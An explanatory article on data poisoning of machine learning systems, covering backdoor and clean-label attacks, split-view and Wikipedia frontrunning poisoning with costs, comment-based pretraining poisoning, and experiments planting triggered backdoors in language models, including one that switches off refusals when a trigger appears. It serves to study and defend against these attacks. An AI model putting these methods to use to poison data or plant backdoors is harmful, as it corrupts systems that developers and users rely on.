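# Data poisoning through uploaded content and public behaviour

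## What does it mean for an attacker to contribute to training data?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a machine learning system's training data, or shapes examples that somebody else will collect, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The first known case dates from 2006, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the United States standards institute (NIST, 2025). In that case, researchers used misleading network traffic to confuse a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms.

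Many systems now learn from contributed data, which is training or evaluation data that people outside the developer upload, edit, rate or shape by their behaviour. An attacker can contribute by posting a picture, changing an encyclopedia entry, clicking a rating or driving down a road, all of which anyone may do without breaking into a system.

### How a model learns from examples

To build a program that recognises traffic signs, a developer collects photographs and labels each one, for example as "stop" or "speed limit". The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the model outputs a guess for each photograph, a loss function measures how far the guess is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. This repeats many times over the whole set. No one writes down what a stop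 sign looks like, so any feature of the photographs that helps reduce the loss can end up in the parameters, including features that only happen to accompany the right answer.

The developer then tests the model on held-out examples, which are labelled photographs not used in training. The share it gets right is its accuracy. In research on poisoning, "clean accuracy" means accuracy on ordinary inputs that contain nothing added by the attacker. A held-out test is good at detecting a model that has merely memorised its training photographs, but it tends to miss faults that appear only on inputs nobody thought to include, such as the faults that stealthier kinds of poisoning produce.

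Developers use outsiders' data because gathering and labelling their own is slow and expensive. Language models also need more text than developers could produce themselves. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text to make the best use of its computing budget. So developers scrape public sources for pre-training, the first and largest stage. They may also use outsiders' data for fine-tuning, the smaller stages that later adjust the model, by recruiting large numbers of people to write sample answers or judge which output is better.

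### Four ways in

The most obvious way to contribute to training data is to upload something and wait for a scraper to collect it. The attacker then controls the input completely and can post as many items as the platform allows, but control over the label varies. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions attached. *Seminar in Computer Security* (Oprea, 2023) describes an attacker who targets such a list after it is published. This attacker can change the content at a few of the addresses, for instance by buying an expired domain, but cannot add addresses or rewrite captions. Similarly, in malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process decide whether the file is labelled malicious. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, so the text serves as its own label and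 whoever writes the page controls both input and label.

An attacker who edits shared content, such as a Wikipedia article, controls the wording and timing of the edit. Other editors can undo it, which limits how much survives. But a dataset built from periodic snapshots captures whatever is on the page at the time, so an edit that lasts only a few minutes can still be included if the snapshot is taken before it is undone. The attacker does not set the snapshot schedule and has to guess it.

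An attacker who contributes feedback controls the label but often not the input, which reverses the usual division of control. The service often picks the item, and the user judges it, for example by marking a message as spam or choosing the better of two answers. A chatbot's user controls much of both, because the user also writes the question. The amount of feedback an attacker can contribute depends on how many accounts they can run and how many ratings the service accepts from each.

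Attackers have the least control when they contribute data only by being observed in public. A car maker that gathers fleet data (sensor recordings from vehicles on public roads) records whoever and whatever is nearby. An attacker can choose how to drive or put an object beside the road, as researchers have tried with billboards, but cannot decide whether a recording car passes, which recordings the maker keeps, or how an annotator labels them. However, the attacker does control the label when the model is trained to predict how other drivers will move, because the recorded movement is itself the right answer.

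### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers commonly write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. In the form that Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, use in their survey of the field, with the attacker's objective left open as in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), it is

$$\max_{D_p \in \Delta} \; A(D_{\text{target}}, \theta^{\star}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p, \theta).$$

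The right-hand part describes ordinary training. $D$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the attacker's examples, and $D \cup D_p$ is the two pooled together. $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, so $\arg\min$ selects the parameters with the lowest loss on the pooled data. These are $\theta^{\star}$, the finished model. The left-hand part describes the attacker's goal and limits. $D_{\text{target}}$ is the set of inputs the attacker cares about, and $A$ scores how well the finished model serves the attacker on them. $\Delta$ is the collection of poison sets the attacker could use, limited by the poisoning budget (how many examples the attacker controls, as a count or a share of the data) and by any restriction on how strange each example may look.

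In this formula, the developer minimises the loss as usual, and the attacker controls only $D_p$. Every change to $D_p$ changes $\theta^{\star}$, so an exact search would require retraining the model for each candidate. This is feasible for small, simple models but infeasible for large neural networks. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) therefore treats most practical attacks as heuristics for this problem. Several of them involve no optimisation by the attacker, who pastes one fixed pattern into many pictures and relies on the model to learn it during training.

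Different choices of $A$ give different attacks. In an **availability attack**, $A$ is the model's error on ordinary inputs. NIST describes an early example in which spam emails contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on them began to block legitimate messages. Developers tend to notice attacks like this because their routine accuracy figures drop. Published availability attacks that use correct-looking labels against deep networks also assume that the attacker controls a large fraction of the training set, which Cinà and colleagues consider unrealistic when the data come from many sources. They left open whether such attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice.

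A **targeted attack** aims to change a model's answers only on particular inputs, so $A$ rewards both wrong answers on those inputs and right answers elsewhere. For example, a retailer might want a spam filter to reject one competitor's email but keep working well for everyone else. The retailer doesn't need to alter the competitor's messages.

A **backdoor** is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the **trigger**. For a backdoor, $D_{\text{target}}$ consists of all inputs that contain the trigger. The usual measure is the **attack success rate**, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Unlike a targeted attack, a backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, first to poison the training data and later to get the trigger into the deployed system's input.

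### BadNets: a sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and a network that finds and classifies signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note on the real sign, onto copies of stop-sign images and changed the labels of those copies to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the clean and altered images together. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned images.

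They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence, but it suggests that a trigger pasted in digitally can also work as a physical object.

The averages don't show that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was the yellow square, and to 76.3% when it was a picture of a bomb. A developer who compared the accuracy for each class with that of an unpoisoned model might have become suspicious.

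The attacker Gu and colleagues imagined was a dishonest company that trains a model on a customer's behalf. It controls the pictures, the labels and the training settings, and the customer sees only the finished network. In a companion experiment with handwritten digits, they report that the backdoor still took hold when altered images made up only 10% of the training data. A contractor could easily alter that much of the data, but it would be an enormous share for somebody uploading pictures to the web. The changed labels also make the attack easier to notice if people look at the data, since a stop sign marked "speed limit" is an obvious mistake.

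### Poison Frogs: when every label is right

A **clean-label attack** removes that weak point because every label is correct, or looks correct, so a person who checks the poisoned examples finds nothing to fix. The attacker can leave the labelling to someone else, so the method suits contributed data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, suggested leaving poisoned pictures on the web for a scraper to find, or reaching a spam filter's training set by emailing people inside an organisation.

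Their method depends on how image networks are built. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws a boundary between classes in that space of features. The attacker picks a target picture $t$, say a fish that the model is to call a dog, and a base picture $b$, an ordinary dog. They then search for a poison picture

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2 ,$$

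where $f(x)$ is the list of features for a picture $x$. The first term pulls the features of $p$ towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. A human labeller sees a dog and writes "dog". Training then has to move the boundary so that $p$ falls on the dog side, and the fish, which sits right beside $p$ in feature space, tends to go with it.

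Shafahi and colleagues tried this first on transfer learning, where a developer takes an existing network, freezes it, and trains only a new last layer. The task was to tell dogs from fish with 900 training pictures of each. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, with a different target and a single poison picture each time, and the network misclassified the target every time. Clean accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The 100% success rate is a share of separate trainings, each with its own target, whereas the rate in *BadNets* is a share of triggered inputs to one model. The set-up favoured the attacker, because a last layer with 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training pictures was certain to fit the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that such a rate is not general.

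When the researchers let all the layers train, one poison was no longer enough. The early layers adjusted to put the disguised picture back among the ordinary examples of its class, and the target stayed with its own class. The researchers then made 50 poisons, each from a different base picture, and overlaid each with an image of the target at 30% opacity. This raised the success rate to about 60% when the goal was to make a small network, working on small pictures, classify a bird as a dog.

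In both experiments the attacker knew the network and its parameters, but not the rest of the training data. Such knowledge is plausible where developers start from a public pre-trained model, and much less so otherwise. Later work relaxed this assumption. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) built poisons that work on networks the attacker has not seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on networks trained from random starting values.

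### Attacks that leave the training data alone

Evasion, in which an attacker alters the input at the moment of use, can look much like poisoning from outside. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a test in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. Nobody had tampered with the classifier's training, so the error disappears when the mirror is removed, whereas a poisoned model carries its fault into every copy, wherever it is used.

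The other kind exploits retrieval, in which a system looks up documents in response to a question and passes both to a language model. Planted text can change the answer without changing the model's parameters. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports a 90% success rate from five planted texts per target question in a database of millions. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), that method works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. Deleting the planted texts from the database removes the cause, but deleting a poisoned page from the web has no effect on a model that has already trained on it. The same web page can be used for both kinds of attack, and an odd answer from a chatbot is not enough to tell which one occurred.

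How much a poisoning attack matters depends on four things: access, budget, effect and realism. Access is what the attacker must control and know. Budget is the number or share of examples they need. Effect is the attack success rate, considered alongside the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Realism is how closely the experiment resembles a working pipeline, including scraping, filtering, relabelling and retraining. *BadNets* reports a strong effect but assumes access that no ordinary contributor has. *Poison Frogs* needs as little as one correctly labelled image, but also requires a known network and a small, simple task.

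## How does an attacker's web page or edit get into a training set?

Developers get web-scale data either as a stored copy or as a list of image addresses and captions. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for training language models, releases a new stored copy about once a month, and everyone who downloads that copy gets the same files. With a list, each user downloads the images from the addresses. Some datasets are published only as lists because of copyright, privacy and storage. The five billion images listed in a dataset called LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes.

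Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker's examples are already in the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could put them there, for both forms of dataset. Both methods use web addresses or articles that the dataset already covers, so the attacker doesn't have to hope that a crawler will find a new page.

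### Split-view poisoning

When an image dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, the pictures at those addresses can change after the maintainer compiles the list. A user who downloads the dataset two years later gets whatever the addresses serve by then. In **split-view poisoning**, an attacker replaces a picture before the user downloads it, so the user trains on a picture the maintainer never saw, paired with the old caption.

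An attacker could break into a website, but taking over its expired domain name is easier and legal. People lease domain names for limited periods, and when a holder stops paying, anyone can lease the name. Every old address under that name then leads to the new holder's server.

To find out how common this is, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by speculators, which tend to be expensive and slow to buy.

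| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
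| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |

Older lists generally have more lapsed domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, so some of the earliest had lapsed before they published the list.

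The study's best-known figure is that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million pictures, at about 0.15 cents each. The price is so low because the attacker pays for domain names, not individual pictures. If a name costs around ten dollars a year, $60 buys six, and each must have hosted several thousand of the listed pictures. The price per picture rises for larger purchases. According to the table, $1,000 buys at least 0.05% of the same dataset, which is about five times as many pictures for nearly seventeen times the money.

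Controlling an old address helps an attacker only if people are still downloading the dataset. To check this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that had hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random, and logged about 15 million requests a month starting in August 2022. To separate real downloads from other traffic, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures across all six domains and if at least half of its requests were for listed pictures. Most of these visitors also requested the pictures in the order of the published list. That order is random, so the match is hard to explain unless they were downloading the dataset.

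The researchers used this rule to count more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The monthly rate ranged from at least 2 for LAION-1B-nolang to at least 29 for Conceptual Captions 3M. The true numbers may be higher, because the rule misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses. Their server answered every image request with an error message, so nobody's dataset changed.

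To test whether the unchanged captions protect a model, the researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they took 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to pictures on cheap expired domains, and replaced all 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated one. The trained model gave the unrelated picture the wrong label in six cases out of ten. In a parallel test, they used captions of pictures that the dataset marks as unsafe, and the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion then rejected nine out of ten harmless pictures. Each target required altering 0.00025% of the dataset.

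The percentages are rough because they come from twenty targets in one training run. LAION-400M's makers had filtered their pairs for a match between picture and caption before they published the list, but a picture swapped in afterwards avoids that check. The experiment did not repeat the check after the download. A careful user might, and would probably catch many pictures that have nothing to do with their captions.

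### Frontrunning poisoning

Even a short-lived Wikipedia edit can end up in a dataset if a snapshot is taken before other editors undo it. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and offers regular snapshots instead, so developers train on those. In **frontrunning poisoning**, the attacker predicts when the snapshot process will reach an article and edits it shortly before.

At the time of the study, the snapshot process copied English Wikipedia twice a month. Each snapshot took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. By comparing old snapshots with the public record of edits, Carlini and colleagues could estimate when the process would reach a given article, to within about an hour. To learn how long a bad edit lasts without vandalising Wikipedia, they searched 18 months of past edits for comments that announce a reversal. About 32% of reversals came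 more than an hour after the edit.

Combining the two, they estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. This assumes one attempt on every article, no defensive measures, and the best timing, which they chose with hindsight. They say that limits on the rate of editing and bans on internet addresses would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. The estimate is otherwise cautious, because it uses the end of each time range least favourable to the attacker and ignores the possibility that an attacker who cares about a few articles would try again.

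The 6.5% seems best read as a rough chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot, not as the share of Wikipedia someone could rewrite. Even that estimate uses ordinary vandalism as a stand-in for poison. A subtle, plausible falsehood might last much longer than a swear word, and thousands of edits in one day would draw attention much sooner.

Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. Of 35 other languages, 22 had higher estimates than English, and the highest was 25.3%. A snapshot of a small encyclopedia finishes sooner, so an attacker can predict more accurately when it will reach a given article. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

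### What maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues reported the expired domains to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and the snapshot problem to Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. They did not attack any deployed model. Six of the datasets now include a hash for each picture, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that users can detect whether the picture has been swapped. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

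According to img2dataset's documentation, the hash check runs only if the user turns it on. Many users have a reason to leave it off, because it also discards pictures that a website has merely resized. Three more datasets with lists of picture addresses (MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb and OBELISC) appeared in 2023, after the first version of the study, and none included hashes. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of their pictures were already on expired domains.

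Reviewers for the conference that accepted the study objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw in established security. Carlini and colleagues answered that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. Both points are fair, since the checks are an old and well-understood remedy, but datasets without them are still vulnerable.

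It is harder to say whether this weakness still exists in 2026, because nobody seems to have published a newer count of expired domains in these datasets. Attackers can certainly still re-register expired domains, and *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), a paper on website security, treats this as a current threat. It cites a campaign that took over the domain of an analytics service closed in 2014 and used it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 online shops. The campaign did not target training data, but it exploited the same misplaced trust in an old address.

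Wikipedia's snapshots have changed more. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a 2025 work plan, describes a new system that produces snapshots from a stored history of each page. The plan's stated reason for the change is reliable delivery, not security. By August 2026, Wikimedia had listed the old snapshots as deprecated. The 6.5% estimate depends on the old system's pace, so it doesn't apply to the new one, which could be harder or easier to predict. Some large developers can also get Wikipedia's content from Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies it to companies and in January 2026 named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners.

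### How much crawled text survives

A common objection is that a poisoned page will probably never reach a language model, because developers throw away most of the text they crawl. A typical pipeline extracts the main text from each page and drops pages that are too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language. It then removes duplicates and keeps only pages that a quality classifier scores highly.

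Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured what such a pipeline does to comments that an attacker leaves on other people's websites. They posted nothing on real sites. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset. They split the chance of inclusion into three parts:

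$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment is extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters}).$$

The measured values were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to 0.13%. Out of 10,000 crawled pages, 340 have comments, about 244 still contain the planted text after extraction, and 13 reach the training set. If an attacker targets only pages with comments, the chance is about 4% per page. The real chance may be lower, because only about 23% of the pages with comments, in a breakdown by platform, let people post without an account, and some sites will block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in a stored page. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

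The filters remove 94.5% of pages with planted comments, only slightly more than the 92.8% they remove of pages with ordinary comments. The filters judge whole pages, and a short comment barely changes a page's score. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but survival did not improve significantly, which fits this explanation. Removing duplicates made no difference either.

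If filters remove clean and poisoned pages at similar rates, they reduce the number of poisoned pages but leave their share of the data nearly unchanged. On these figures, the poisoned share of pages with comments would fall by about a quarter. Random sampling after the filters has the same effect because it removes all kinds of pages at the same rate. Uneven sampling can help the attacker. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) points out that nearly all training mixtures include Wikipedia and that developers often give it extra weight, so a poisoned article appears in training more often than its size would suggest.

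Some kinds of content drop out almost completely. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts, because browsers load adverts after the page arrives and Common Crawl stores the page before they load. An attacker can also exploit differences between what people see and what a program extracts. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) shows this with PDFs whose visible text differs from the text a parser reads.

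Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison much better than others. In a test by Graf and colleagues, strings of random characters survived rewriting in about 1% of documents, and a nonsense trigger word survived in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%, because a rewriter that aims to preserve meaning also preserves false claims.

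In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI run on the live web to frustrate crawlers. Some of these tools trap a crawler in an endless maze of meaningless pages, and one serves deliberately faulty text and code. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources, and nothing generated by the tools at five others. One maze page from early 2025 got through the whole process from crawl to released dataset and is in FineWeb, which is used for training language models, though this is no evidence that any model behaves differently. Zhang and colleagues also ran samples through copies of public filtering pipelines. The filters removed most of the maze text in its usual form but let through the faulty code almost as often as genuine code, because they check how a document is written, not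 whether it is correct.

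## How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of a language model's training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, mostly assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the tokens. A fixed share becomes harder to reach as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. Under the common "Chinchilla-optimal" rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens, so an attacker who needs 0.1% has to supply 260 million. If attackers really needed a fixed share, larger training sets would be safer because they dilute the poison.

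Earlier experiments could not test this assumption. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% of the data always meant one million tokens. Either the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens could explain the result. To find out which matters, researchers have to keep the number of poisoned tokens fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

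### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

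Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. The attacker wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. In its account of the study, Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because it can be measured as soon as pre-training ends. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

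The team measured gibberish by its perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, this is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that could come next at each step, so fluent text has a low perplexity and random text a very high one. The researchers gave each model 300 clean passages to continue, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had noticeably degraded by then.

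The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. This attack therefore requires between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and that number hardly changed while the clean data grew more than twentyfold.

The number of poisoned documents needed did vary a little with model size, which is why the paper's title includes "near-constant". In Anthropic's charts of the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model began to produce gibberish about three quarters of the way through training, after roughly 190 of them. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began after about 140 to 150. The smallest model also showed the weakest effect at the end, so if anything the larger models were easier to poison.

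The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the poisoned share was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%.$$

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same dataset would have to supply about 155,000 documents of that length, some 620 times as many.

Figures differ for how much text the smallest model was trained on. The paper's abstract gives a range of 6 to 260 billion tokens, but 20 tokens for each of the model's 600 million parameters is 12 billion. The paper's figure for this model's poisoned share, 0.0035%, also implies 12 billion. The 6 billion figure fits the extra runs on half the usual text.

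### A second backdoor, and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose makers published copies saved throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poisoned text that taught the model to switch from English to German after three Latin words. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

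Training adjusts a model's parameters once per batch of examples. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each example less effective. The researchers suspect that poisoning a model takes a certain number of successive adjustments that include poisoned examples. If so, the number of poisoned documents matters separately from their length. The main experiment can't confirm this, because all its poisoned documents were made the same way and had similar lengths.

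The German backdoor required thousands of poisoned examples rather than 250, but the number again hardly depended on the amount of clean data. In one test, the researchers trained Pythia on batches of only poisoned examples, and the attack worked after about four batches of 1,024 examples each. It took about the same number of batches whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through its training.

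The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. This was also true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. To make that model switch to German in more than 80% of triggered cases, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With a high learning rate, which makes each adjustment larger, 20 poisoned examples were enough, while a low one required 90.

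For these GPT-3.5-turbo runs, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. Solving for $\beta$ shows that the number required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$, which is extremely slow. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to datasets of trillions of tokens.

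### Why a count can matter more than a share

A language model learns which tokens tend to follow a given context. Suppose an attacker plants $k$ examples of some context, and the same context appears in clean text at a rate $r$, so that $N$ clean documents contain about $rN$ examples of it. The attacker's share of everything the model sees about that context is then

$$s = \frac{k}{k + rN}.$$

If the context is a rare trigger, $r$ is practically zero and $s$ is close to 1, however large $N$ becomes. In the 250-document experiment, almost all the training text that followed the trigger was gibberish, and adding billions of clean tokens didn't change that.

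For a false claim about an ordinary subject, $r$ is not zero. Suppose 250 planted pages state that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, and 250 genuine pages state that it is dangerous. The attacker then controls half the text on that question. If the developer collects ten times as much clean data, there are 2,500 genuine pages and the attacker's share falls to 9%. To get back to half, the attacker must plant ten times as many pages.

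This calculation is greatly simplified. Training on unrelated clean text also changes the parameters and can weaken a learned association, so a rare trigger isn't fully protected from dilution. Larger models may offset some of this dilution by learning more from each example. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

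For backdoors with a rare trigger, the evidence indicates that the effectiveness of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. Other kinds of damage do seem to depend on the share. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, therefore goes too far when it cites the 250-document result as showing that only the number matters for poisoning in general.

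One such kind is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose. They found roughly

$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $P$ is perplexity, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $C$ and $a$ vary with the model's size and the length of training. If this relationship holds as datasets grow, doubling the clean data while the poison stays fixed halves $\varepsilon$ and divides the damage by about $2^{a}$. Their experiments used much larger poisoned shares than backdoor research does, so they are weak evidence about what a few hundred documents would do.

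### False claims without a trigger

Graf and colleagues, whose work on website comments appears in the previous section, also trained models on planted opinions without a trigger, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus. They used five model sizes from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, and checked whether each model gave a higher probability to statements that favoured the attacker's choice.

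Larger poisoned shares shifted the models' preferences further. At a given share, the shift after pre-training was about the same at every model size, particularly at the higher shares. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the largest saw about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, yet shifted by a similar amount. We would expect this if the share matters, but Graf and colleagues did not set out to test this and never held the count fixed.

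In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models, by replacing some of its text with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The researchers propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. This doesn't require finding the poisoned data first.

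A share of 0.001% is about six times the share in the largest 250-document run. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, it would be a million tokens, more than twice what the gibberish backdoor required. The misinformation has a wider effect, though, because the errors can reach anyone who asks about the subject. The calculation above suggests that a dataset ten times as large would require considerably more misinformation, but the result does not show whether it would require ten times as much.

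It also suggests that some medical subjects are easier to corrupt than others. A supplement to the medical study counts how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. Most of the mentions come from PubMed, a collection of biomedical research. False claims about blood pressure would therefore appear alongside a large body of mostly reliable text, while false claims about an obscure medicine may have very little text to contradict them.

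### What later training removes

A backdoor matters to users only if it survives fine-tuning, which usually includes examples of refusing harmful requests.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested four attacks through fine-tuning on sample answers and then on judgements of which answer is better, using models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% of the pre-training tokens poisoned:

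| Attack | Trigger? | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the user's private prompt | Yes | Survived, and in models above 1 billion parameters extracted more than a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Prefer one product or false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

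The gibberish attack also survived when only 0.001% of tokens were poisoned. It is harder to interpret why the last attack failed. The trigger still changed the models' output, often making it incoherent, and the researchers suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour. These models had trained on only about 5% of the text used for a full version of the same model.

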